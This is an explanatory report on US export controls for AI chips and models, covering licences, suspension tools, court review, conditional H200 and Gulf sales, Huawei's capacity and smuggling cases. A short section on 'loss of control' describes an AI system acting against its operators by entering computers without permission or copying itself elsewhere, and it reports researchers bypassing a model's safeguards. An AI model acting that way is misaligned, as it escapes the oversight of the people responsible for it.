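# Suspending exports of AI chips and AI models on security grounds after diversion or loss of control

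## How governments stop exports, and what counts as diversion or loss of control

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, who may receive them and what the recipients may do with them. Most exports need no permission, but exporters of sensitive items must first get a licence. To halt exports of an item, a government can withdraw existing licences, refuse new ones, or require a licence for exports that did not previously need one. The United States has applied these controls since October 2022 to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and in June 2026 it applied them for the first time to finished AI models. American law dominates the subject because the United States controls most of the technology and because its rules still apply to an item after it leaves the country.

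A suspension is any government act, whatever its legal form, that stops exports for a time or until the exporter meets certain conditions. One common reason for a suspension is diversion, the movement of an exported item to a user, place or use that its export terms did not allow. For example, a server sold to a data centre in Malaysia might turn up in Shenzhen. Another reason is loss of control, which has two different meanings in writing about AI.

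### Licences and what they attach to

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for the American system. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern items with both civil and military uses. The regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A firm in Singapore that resells a controlled chip to a buyer in a neighbouring country may therefore need permission from the US government.

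A licence is government permission to export an item. Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a licence usually lasts four years, and one for physical goods sets a quantity and a dollar value. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. Some exports can go ahead without a licence under a "license exception", which the Bureau defines as an authorisation to ship, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need one.

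A licence requirement can mean some paperwork or something close to an embargo, depending largely on how officials review applications. In its main chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to Macau or to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It set a presumption of approval for the other destinations the rule covered, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS can therefore turn a paperwork requirement into a near-embargo, or the reverse, by changing only the presumption.

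Controls can apply to a destination, an end user or an end use. A destination control covers every item of a given type going to a given country. Customs officers can enforce it easily, but traders can evade it just as easily by shipping through a neighbouring territory. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its October 2022 chip controls on China to Macau partly for this reason, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

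An end-user control applies to a company or class of companies wherever they operate, while an end-use control applies to what an item will be used for. Both appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a section of the EAR that BIS has amended several times. Under this section, the chip controls can cover a Chinese cloud company's data centre even in a country not otherwise subject to them, and an exporter needs a licence for ordinary chips if it knows they will go into a supercomputer in China.

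The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), combines the approaches. Published in November, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. It also requires them for chips going to data centres anywhere that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

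### What an exporter "knows"

End-use controls bind an exporter who has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Under the EAR, this includes both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. Officials may infer such awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids facts. A seller who notices that a small trading company wants a thousand AI servers, and deliberately asks no questions, may therefore legally have "knowledge" of a forbidden use.

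Companies have begun to pay penalties under the wider half of the definition of knowledge. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) describes a $140 million resolution that BIS and the Justice Department announced in July 2025 with a maker of chip-design software over its exports to China. BIS's part of the resolution depended on what the company had reason to know, including what it was aware was highly probable. Carlson calls this an escalation in how BIS uses the term. Even so, if a buyer hides the real destination well enough, an honest seller has no knowledge of it and does not breach the end-use rule. BIS can close that gap by telling the seller that a particular export needs a licence.

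### When showing something counts as exporting it

An export can take place without anything crossing a border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The reasoning is that controlling blueprints at the port would achieve little if a visiting engineer could study them in California and fly home. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15 Release*, release includes inspection that reveals the technology and spoken or written exchanges of it. The deemed export rule does not cover naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance. It also does not cover object code,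 the form of a program that a computer executes and people can hardly read.

It is much less clear whether a person who uses an AI model receives an export. The user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry relied on for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite view in a letter that required Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a licence before any foreign national used its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models.

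The department's best argument is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, so that access gradually transfers the capability. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak as a reading of the present rules. Engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. That comparison is hard to rebut, but it shows only that the rules fit AI badly and doesn't settle whether Congress should change them.

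### Two meanings of loss of control

In export law, "loss of control" most naturally means that the exporter or its government can no longer oversee who uses a model or how. A thief may copy the weights, an approved customer may pass them on, or users may bypass the safeguards of a model that has never left its developer's servers. According to Mayer Brown, the Anthropic letter followed reports that researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and gained unrestricted access to its ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

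AI safety researchers often use "loss of control" differently, to mean that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions, for instance by entering computers it has no permission to use or by copying itself to another machine. This can happen without smuggling, theft or a sale to a forbidden customer.

The difference matters because the ordinary legal tests concern people and what they do with an item. BIS must find, for example, a risk of diversion to a military-intelligence user, a company whose activities run against American interests, or an impending violation of the rules. An AI system acting on its own does not fit easily into any of these tests. A government that feared such behaviour would have to argue that a hostile party could exploit it, or rely on a broader power. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which Commerce cited in the Anthropic letter, may be such a power. It allows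 interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security, and its wording does not require that anyone has done wrong.

Chips and models also differ in what a government can do after an export has gone wrong. A chip is a physical object that is in only one place at a time, so a government can in principle trace it. Factories make a known number of chips, the licence caps how many may be exported, and shipments leave invoices and customs records. If BIS changes its mind while the goods are at sea, it can order the carrier to return them or unload them at any port of call. An inspector can visit the data centre named on the licence and count the machines to see if any are missing. In practice, tracing often fails because smugglers forge papers and swap labels.

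Model weights are a file that, together with the model's architecture, makes up the entire working model, according to the Harvard Law Review. A copy runs as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal that a copy was made. The licensing rules already treat goods differently from software and technology, setting quantity and value limits only for goods. Once someone has a copy on a computer beyond the reach of American police, a new order can forbid further transfers and expose violators to punishment, but it cannot bring the file back, and nobody can be sure how many more copies exist.

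A model that stays on its developer's servers is far easier to stop than chips that have shipped or weights that have leaked. Anthropic switched off both of its models for all users worldwide on the day it received the letter. Timing therefore matters most for weights, because a suspension order does little good after the first leak.

### The security reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has added to its reasons for controlling these items over four years. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) targeted China and covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A year later BIS simplified the technical limits and widened the list of countries. Its main measure for a chip is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

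BIS argued in 2023 that advanced chips and supercomputers help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-technology surveillance. It added that AI models trained on the chips could improve the design and use of such weapons, and that China sought those models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. By November 2026 the list of threats also included cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". Intelligence work now appears alongside military work throughout. The same rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

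Security is hard to separate from economic rivalry here, and ECRA does little to separate them. It treats American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing as part of national security. During the 2023 consultation, a member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American goods. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and intended to keep its own as focused as possible. In doing so, it conceded that a halt protects security only to the extent that the buyer cannot get something comparable elsewhere.

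### The American tools

BIS has five main ways to stop an export, which differ in how much officials must show and how long the stop can last.

| Tool | Who decides | What officials must show | Speed | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension or revocation of a licence (15 CFR 750.8) | BIS | No set test; no violation necessary | At once, without notice | No fixed limit | To the Under Secretary within 45 days; no automatic stay |
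| Is-informed letter (for chips, 15 CFR 744.23(b)) | Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or a person acting at that official's direction | "Unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, a listed end use | At once, even by word of mouth; written notice within two working days | No fixed limit | No express bar, so the same 45-day route appears open |
| Entity List (15 CFR 744.11 and 744.16) | End-User Review Committee: majority to add, unanimity to remove | Reasonable cause, from specific facts, to believe that a party acts against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so | Vote within 30 days of a proposal, unless all members agree to wait; then publication | Until the committee removes the entry | Removal request to the committee; no further appeal within BIS |
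| Temporary denial order (15 CFR 766.24) | Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, at BIS's request | Public interest requires the order to prevent an "imminent" violation | At once, without a hearing | Up to 180 days, renewable; renewals of up to a year for repeated violations | To an administrative law judge at any time, then the Under Secretary; no stay |
| New rule | BIS | No set test, but the rule must serve ECRA's purposes | On publication, if BIS so chooses | Until BIS amends it | None; anyone may ask BIS to change it |

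Of the ways to stop exports, suspending a licence requires the least of officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) reworded its rule to make clear that it could act without an actual or expected violation, to prevent licensed exports in which the United States had since acquired an interest, including a foreign policy interest. BIS can also withdraw licence exceptions. It is somewhat unclear whether a suspension can be appealed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules exclude actions under part 764 of the EAR, and the eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures* lists licence suspension among the measures in that part. The rules are probably better read as allowing an appeal, because the power to suspend comes from part 750.

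An is-informed letter can also stop exports that never needed a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, that the government keeps them private, and that they often come before broader public restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter requires no formal sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which do review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing open rules that apply to everyone. Speed and secrecy are useful when a shipment is about to leave, but they are harder to defend for a restriction that lasts for months and affects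 thousands of customers.

The Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may send specified items without a licence. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury votes on whom to add or remove. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets a department that loses a vote appeal to two higher committees and finally to the President. Adding a party is far easier than removing one, because a single department can vote against removal and force the others to appeal. BIS used the list against Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting chips.

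A temporary denial order is an emergency measure that can cut a suspected violator off from all American exports. Under the eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, officials can show that a violation is "imminent" if it is about to happen, or if it is likely because an earlier one was significant, deliberate, covert or apt to recur. Unlike the letters, the order is public, and in it BIS must define the violation it fears and explain why it skipped a hearing. On appeal, the judge has ten working days to recommend an outcome, and the Under Secretary has five more to decide. A change by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) allowed renewals of up to a year, so a temporary order can last for years if BIS keeps proving its case.

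New rules apply to everyone at once, and BIS often issues them before taking public comments. In 2023 it defended this practice by arguing that a six-month delay to the first chip controls would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The November 2026 rule took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. BIS has been less orderly when loosening controls. In May 2025 it announced by press release that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 framework that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights. It did not formally rescind the regulations until November 2026. In the meantime GAO, the congressional watchdog, decided that the press release was itself a rule that the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress.

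### How far the courts can intervene

An affected company would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions by federal agencies. Under ECRA it generally cannot, because the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts everything done under the export control provisions, with two exceptions, from the Act's public comment rules and its chapter on judicial review. The President must notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the EAR, but the section gives those committees no veto.

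A company can still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, beyond its legal powers. Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, explained how little this claim offers. Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and the Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List for alleged forced labour. The company pointed out that the ECRA clause creating the list refers to threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and that only another clause mentions human rights.

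This argument might have been respectable under ordinary review, but in an *ultra vires* case the challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An earlier decision that Katsas quoted had compared this kind of claim to "a Hail Mary pass". The court found no such prohibition. ECRA also lets the Secretary of Commerce take any other action needed to carry out the law, unless another law forbids it, and the judges owed the executive extra deference on foreign affairs and national security. They also doubted that a company could ever base such a claim on BIS breaking its own regulations rather than the statute.

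Under the ruling, a company could lose a dispute about an AI model even if most export lawyers agreed that answering a foreign user's question is not a "release" of technology, because the government's misreading of an ambiguous term is not enough for the company to win. Constitutional claims are a separate matter. Changji had pleaded one under the Due Process Clause but did not rely on it when requesting an injunction. If a case does reach a judge, the government may submit classified evidence that the other side never sees.

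Moloney (2025) accepts that BIS needs discretion to protect national security but criticises Entity List decisions for their lack of transparency, long delays and limited judicial review. The criticism applies more strongly to is-informed letters, which involve no committee vote or published entry. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the June 2026 letter in court, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The company dropped the suit after international access to the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

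## Conditional licences: the H20, H200 and Gulf chip sales

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, learned on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. It had designed the H20 for that market, with computing power below the limits BIS set in 2023. The licence requirement halted sales until August. In January 2026 the US government made licences available for the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's TPP, provided that exporters and their Chinese customers met a list of security conditions. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it held licences to do so.

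### The H20 halt and its reversal

BIS stopped exports of the H20 with an is-informed letter. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip fetches data from its memory, and interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. TPP includes neither. The H20 was weak at raw arithmetic but strong on both bandwidth measures, so a buyer could wire thousands of them together into a capable machine. The government cited the risk that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one, and did not allege that Nvidia had broken a rule.

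Nvidia first estimated that the letter would cost it $5.5 billion, according to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The final charge was $4.5 billion, for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). That was about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, in which it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the halt. Nellis and Freifeld also reported that the Commerce Department had restricted the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

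In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. The Commerce Department began issuing them in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the change to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets and argued that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Neither reason addressed the security concern about supercomputers that had led to the suspension. Because the government lifted the suspension as part of a trade bargain, exporters had little idea what might end a future one.

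The reopening produced hardly any sales. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, as the newsletter Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported, though it sold about $650 million of them elsewhere. That quarter ended before the licences were granted, so its sales are weak evidence of demand. The next quarter is better evidence, because Nvidia had licences and still sold only about $50 million. By then, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security holes in the chip and were discouraging Chinese firms from buying it.

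### The January 2026 conditions

President Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials can approve licences under case-by-case review, but approval is not guaranteed. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify for this review.

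The opening covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Because a Taiwanese manufacturer makes the H200, the chips have to enter the United States before going on to China. While they are there, a laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government took its share as an import tariff this time.

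Most of the conditions are certifications, which are signed statements that the exporter supports with evidence when it applies. A false certification can void the licence. The table shows how each condition might fail. Its last two columns are inferences from the rule and from BIS's general powers, except for the suspension tied to testing laboratories, which BIS wrote into the rule.

| Condition | Sign of a breach | Who would probably notice | What BIS could suspend |
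|---|---|---|---|
| Exports to China and Macau stay within 50% of US shipments of the same product | Chinese sales exceed half of American sales | BIS, from sales and customs records | Further exports of that product |
| American customers come first | Late US orders, or factory capacity moved to chips for China | The customers left waiting | Exports until the backlog clears |
| A US laboratory tests every shipment | A sample outperforms the declared specification, or the laboratory has ties to a party | The laboratory, or BIS | The shipment, or case-by-case review for every exporter that uses the laboratory |
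| The buyer screens its customers and secures the site | A military or blacklisted user, or missing machines | The data-centre operator, or intelligence agencies | Undelivered chips for that buyer |
| No unauthorised remote access | An undisclosed user, or trained model weights in the wrong hands | The data-centre operator | Undelivered chips for that operator |

The 50% cap is the easiest condition to enforce, because both sales figures come from invoices. If American customers have taken a million H200s, Nvidia may send up to 500,000 to China. BIS's introduction to the rule counts the amount of the product shipped, while the regulation itself counts total TPP. Both measures give the same limit for a single model, but they could give different limits for an exporter that sells faster and slower versions. The American total covers all sales from the chip's first commercial sale to the date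 of the application, so the ceiling stops rising once American buyers move on to newer chips. The cap limits how much computing power China gets relative to the United States, but it doesn't restrict who in China uses it.

The condition on American supply is harder to judge. An exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for Americans. A delayed order is easy enough to prove, but it is debatable what a Taiwanese factory would have made instead, and the exporter holds most of the evidence.

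The laboratory tests a sample of chips from a batch and checks their processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity against the figures in the application. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. Testing should catch a faster chip labelled as an H200, but it doesn't prevent diversion because it can't show where the chip ends up.

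BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, by letter or by a notice on its website. Every exporter that uses the laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it tells BIS that it has chosen another qualified one. This is a true suspension, since it has both a trigger and a way to end it, but the trigger concerns the laboratory rather than the exporter or the Chinese buyer. As worded, the rule affects how BIS reviews applications and leaves existing licences in place. In practice, shipments under those licences would stop too, because a qualified laboratory must test each one before export.

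The exporter gives BIS the buyer's description of its "know your customer" procedures, the steps it takes to find out who its clients really are. The exporter also describes the site's physical security and certifies that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. Much of this is the buyer's account of itself, which the exporter vouches for. BIS has promised to check the certifications routinely by whatever methods it considers appropriate. But its officers can inspect a data centre in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation, and the rule sets no schedule of visits.

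The remote access terms go furthest. The exporter must name the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of them. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not let a military or blacklisted party use the chips or any algorithm trained on them. It also may not pass model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, publish the weights of their models. Under a literal reading, publishing the weights of a model trained on rented H200s would breach the restriction on weights, and BIS did not address this in the rule.

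Other breaches of the remote access terms would be very hard for BIS to detect, because the evidence would be in login and billing records held by the Chinese operator, which would lose its supply of chips if it reported itself. If BIS did find out, it could withhold chips that had not yet shipped and penalise the companies involved, but it couldn't switch off the ones already running. The threat of suspension therefore weakens as more of a buyer's order is delivered.

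### What BIS approved and what arrived

Companies and officials normally keep licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA to publish the records for AI chips going to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026 (Reuters, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026).

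EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down the approvals by buyer. Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each got approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD through subsidiaries. BIS approved 75,000 each for Alibaba, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The figure of 75,000 recurs so often that officials were probably using it as a limit on what each buyer could get from each supplier, although the January rule contains no such limit.

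The approvals also roughly indicate how loose the 50% cap is. For all 879,868 chips to ship within the cap, American customers must have bought about 1.76 million chips of the same models. Shipping the full 3.4 million would have required American purchases of 6.8 million.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being listed does not by itself breach the licences, because the January rule bars "military end users", which the EAR define separately. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some recipients to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The power to suspend licences without a violation is meant for new information of this kind. The committee also alleged that some of Nvidia's requests relied on possible smuggling fronts as go-betweens.

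The BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

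Far more chips were held up on the way, with about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported that a Chinese university's procurement result in October listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $60,000. Either Nvidia booked most of those sales in other quarters, or it had not yet booked them, or the estimate is too high.

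The stockpile is awkward for BIS whatever its true size. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips have already left American territory. BIS can forbid anyone to transfer them to an unapproved user, but it cannot force their return. The holders also have an obvious temptation to resell hundreds of thousands of valuable chips that they have no permitted way to move on.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace". BIS had published its new rule on remote access and diversion the day before,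 and Beijing was still refusing large imports, so there were at least two plausible causes. Washington had stopped H20 sales by order, but the American licences for the H200 stayed valid, and it was mainly the Chinese government and then Nvidia that stopped those sales.

### The Gulf licences

American officials worry less about Gulf buyers themselves than about chips being resold to China or computing time being rented to Chinese companies. Exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have required licences since 2023, under a presumption of approval.

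During Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run data centres there. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, including protections against diversion, and to invest in data centres in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", without listing them.

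The Gulf buyers thus got a newer and much faster chip than any Chinese company could legally buy, on terms that aren't public. The conditions on sales to China are published in the regulations, so anyone can argue about whether a buyer has met them, but only the governments and companies involved know what would count as a breach in the Gulf. A suspension there could come without warning, and BIS could overlook a violation without anyone else knowing.

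In other ways the Gulf terms are easier to enforce. The authorisations set a fixed quantity, so the US government can hold back the next batch if reports fall short. Where an American cloud company operates the machines, the login records belong to a company that American prosecutors can reach, a safeguard the H200 conditions lack. The UAE also has reason to cooperate with inspections, since it wants many more chips than it has received. Diversion is still possible, but a breach would be more likely to come to light, and the buyer would lose more from a suspension.

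### Would a suspension only help Huawei?

The usual objection to halting sales is that Chinese buyers will turn to Chinese chips, especially Huawei's, and that the United States will lose revenue and influence over how the world builds AI. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, made this case for years. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument holds only if Chinese factories can fill the gap and American sales keep Chinese buyers loyal.

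The evidence is mostly against him on the first point. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. It uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled them. It puts Horinger's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the H200's predecessor, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

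One site is limited evidence about a whole country, and the margin of error is wide, but the same study also gives national figures. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each with roughly 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the 879,868 chips that BIS approved in six months would provide more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold. The stock reported in Hong Kong would by itself equal seven sites like Horinger.

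Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. It also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling in an additional ten times its domestic memory supply would raise that to only about 11%.

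The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The House records later showed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million, so the case was less extreme than it had looked.

Chinese chips are still good enough for a lot of work. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips already running popular models and beginning to train new ones. However, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips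 as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Prices also suggest continued demand for Western chips. By late October 2026, a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server was about triple the figure a year earlier, although a quote doesn't show what buyers actually paid. A suspension would probably leave China with less computing power for at least two years and push more of its engineers to learn Huawei's tools.

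The claim about loyalty has held up less well. Washington reopened sales twice, and both times Beijing held its companies back from buying because it wants to reduce their dependence on American technology. Licences cannot preserve influence over buyers whose own government won't let them buy. Huang's side fairly replies that the sudden halt of April 2025 made Beijing distrust American supply in the first place. The halt may well have deepened that distrust, but China was funding its own chip industry long before the H20 letter, and the risk of another halt gives Beijing little reason to change course.

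In the Gulf, Huawei's limited supply works in Washington's favour, because a buyer that loses its American licences in the next few years will mostly have to wait for chips. Cottier and Bye rate Nvidia's newest widely sold chips at about 2.5 H100s each. If the Commerce Department was counting single processors, 35,000 of them would have slightly more computing power than the whole of Horinger. Huawei is short of chips for its customers at home and could not replace such an order soon. G42 had also already agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

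## Smuggled chips: the prosecutions and the plan to check chip locations

Advanced American chips also reach China without a licence. Smugglers were moving Nvidia's H200 there months before the US government allowed its sale to China. A government can suspend exports over diversion only if it detects the diversion, and the best public evidence of how governments detect it comes from the criminal cases that US prosecutors brought in 2025 and 2026.

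### Operation Gatekeeper

On 10 October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million of the funding came from China by wire transfer. Prosecutors did not say how many chips were involved, but at $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300.

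The chips left the United States for mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations under false paperwork. In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that middlemen obtained chips by naming customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Some of these deals would have looked to the seller like ordinary domestic sales, which export controls barely cover.

The court kept Hsu's plea sealed for about two months. During that time, agents arrested Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Both faced conspiracy charges. The government also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

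Hsu pleaded guilty a year after the first known shipment and five months after the last. He faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling and agreed to cooperate in return for a possible reduction in his sentence, Covering Katy News reported in *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

CyberScoop reported that BIS investigators had called the smuggled chips some of the most sensitive technology under US export law. But by then the government had changed its policy, making the H200 eligible for licences to China three months after the plea. Hsu had no licence, so the change gave him no defence. It does weaken the claim that an H200 in China is dangerous in itself, although a smuggled one arrives without the checks on users that a licence imposes.

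### The Supermicro servers

Prosecutors opened a much larger case in March 2026 over servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company. They charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, servers assembled in the United States went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to a company in Southeast Asia, which posed as the final user and sent them on to China in unmarked boxes.

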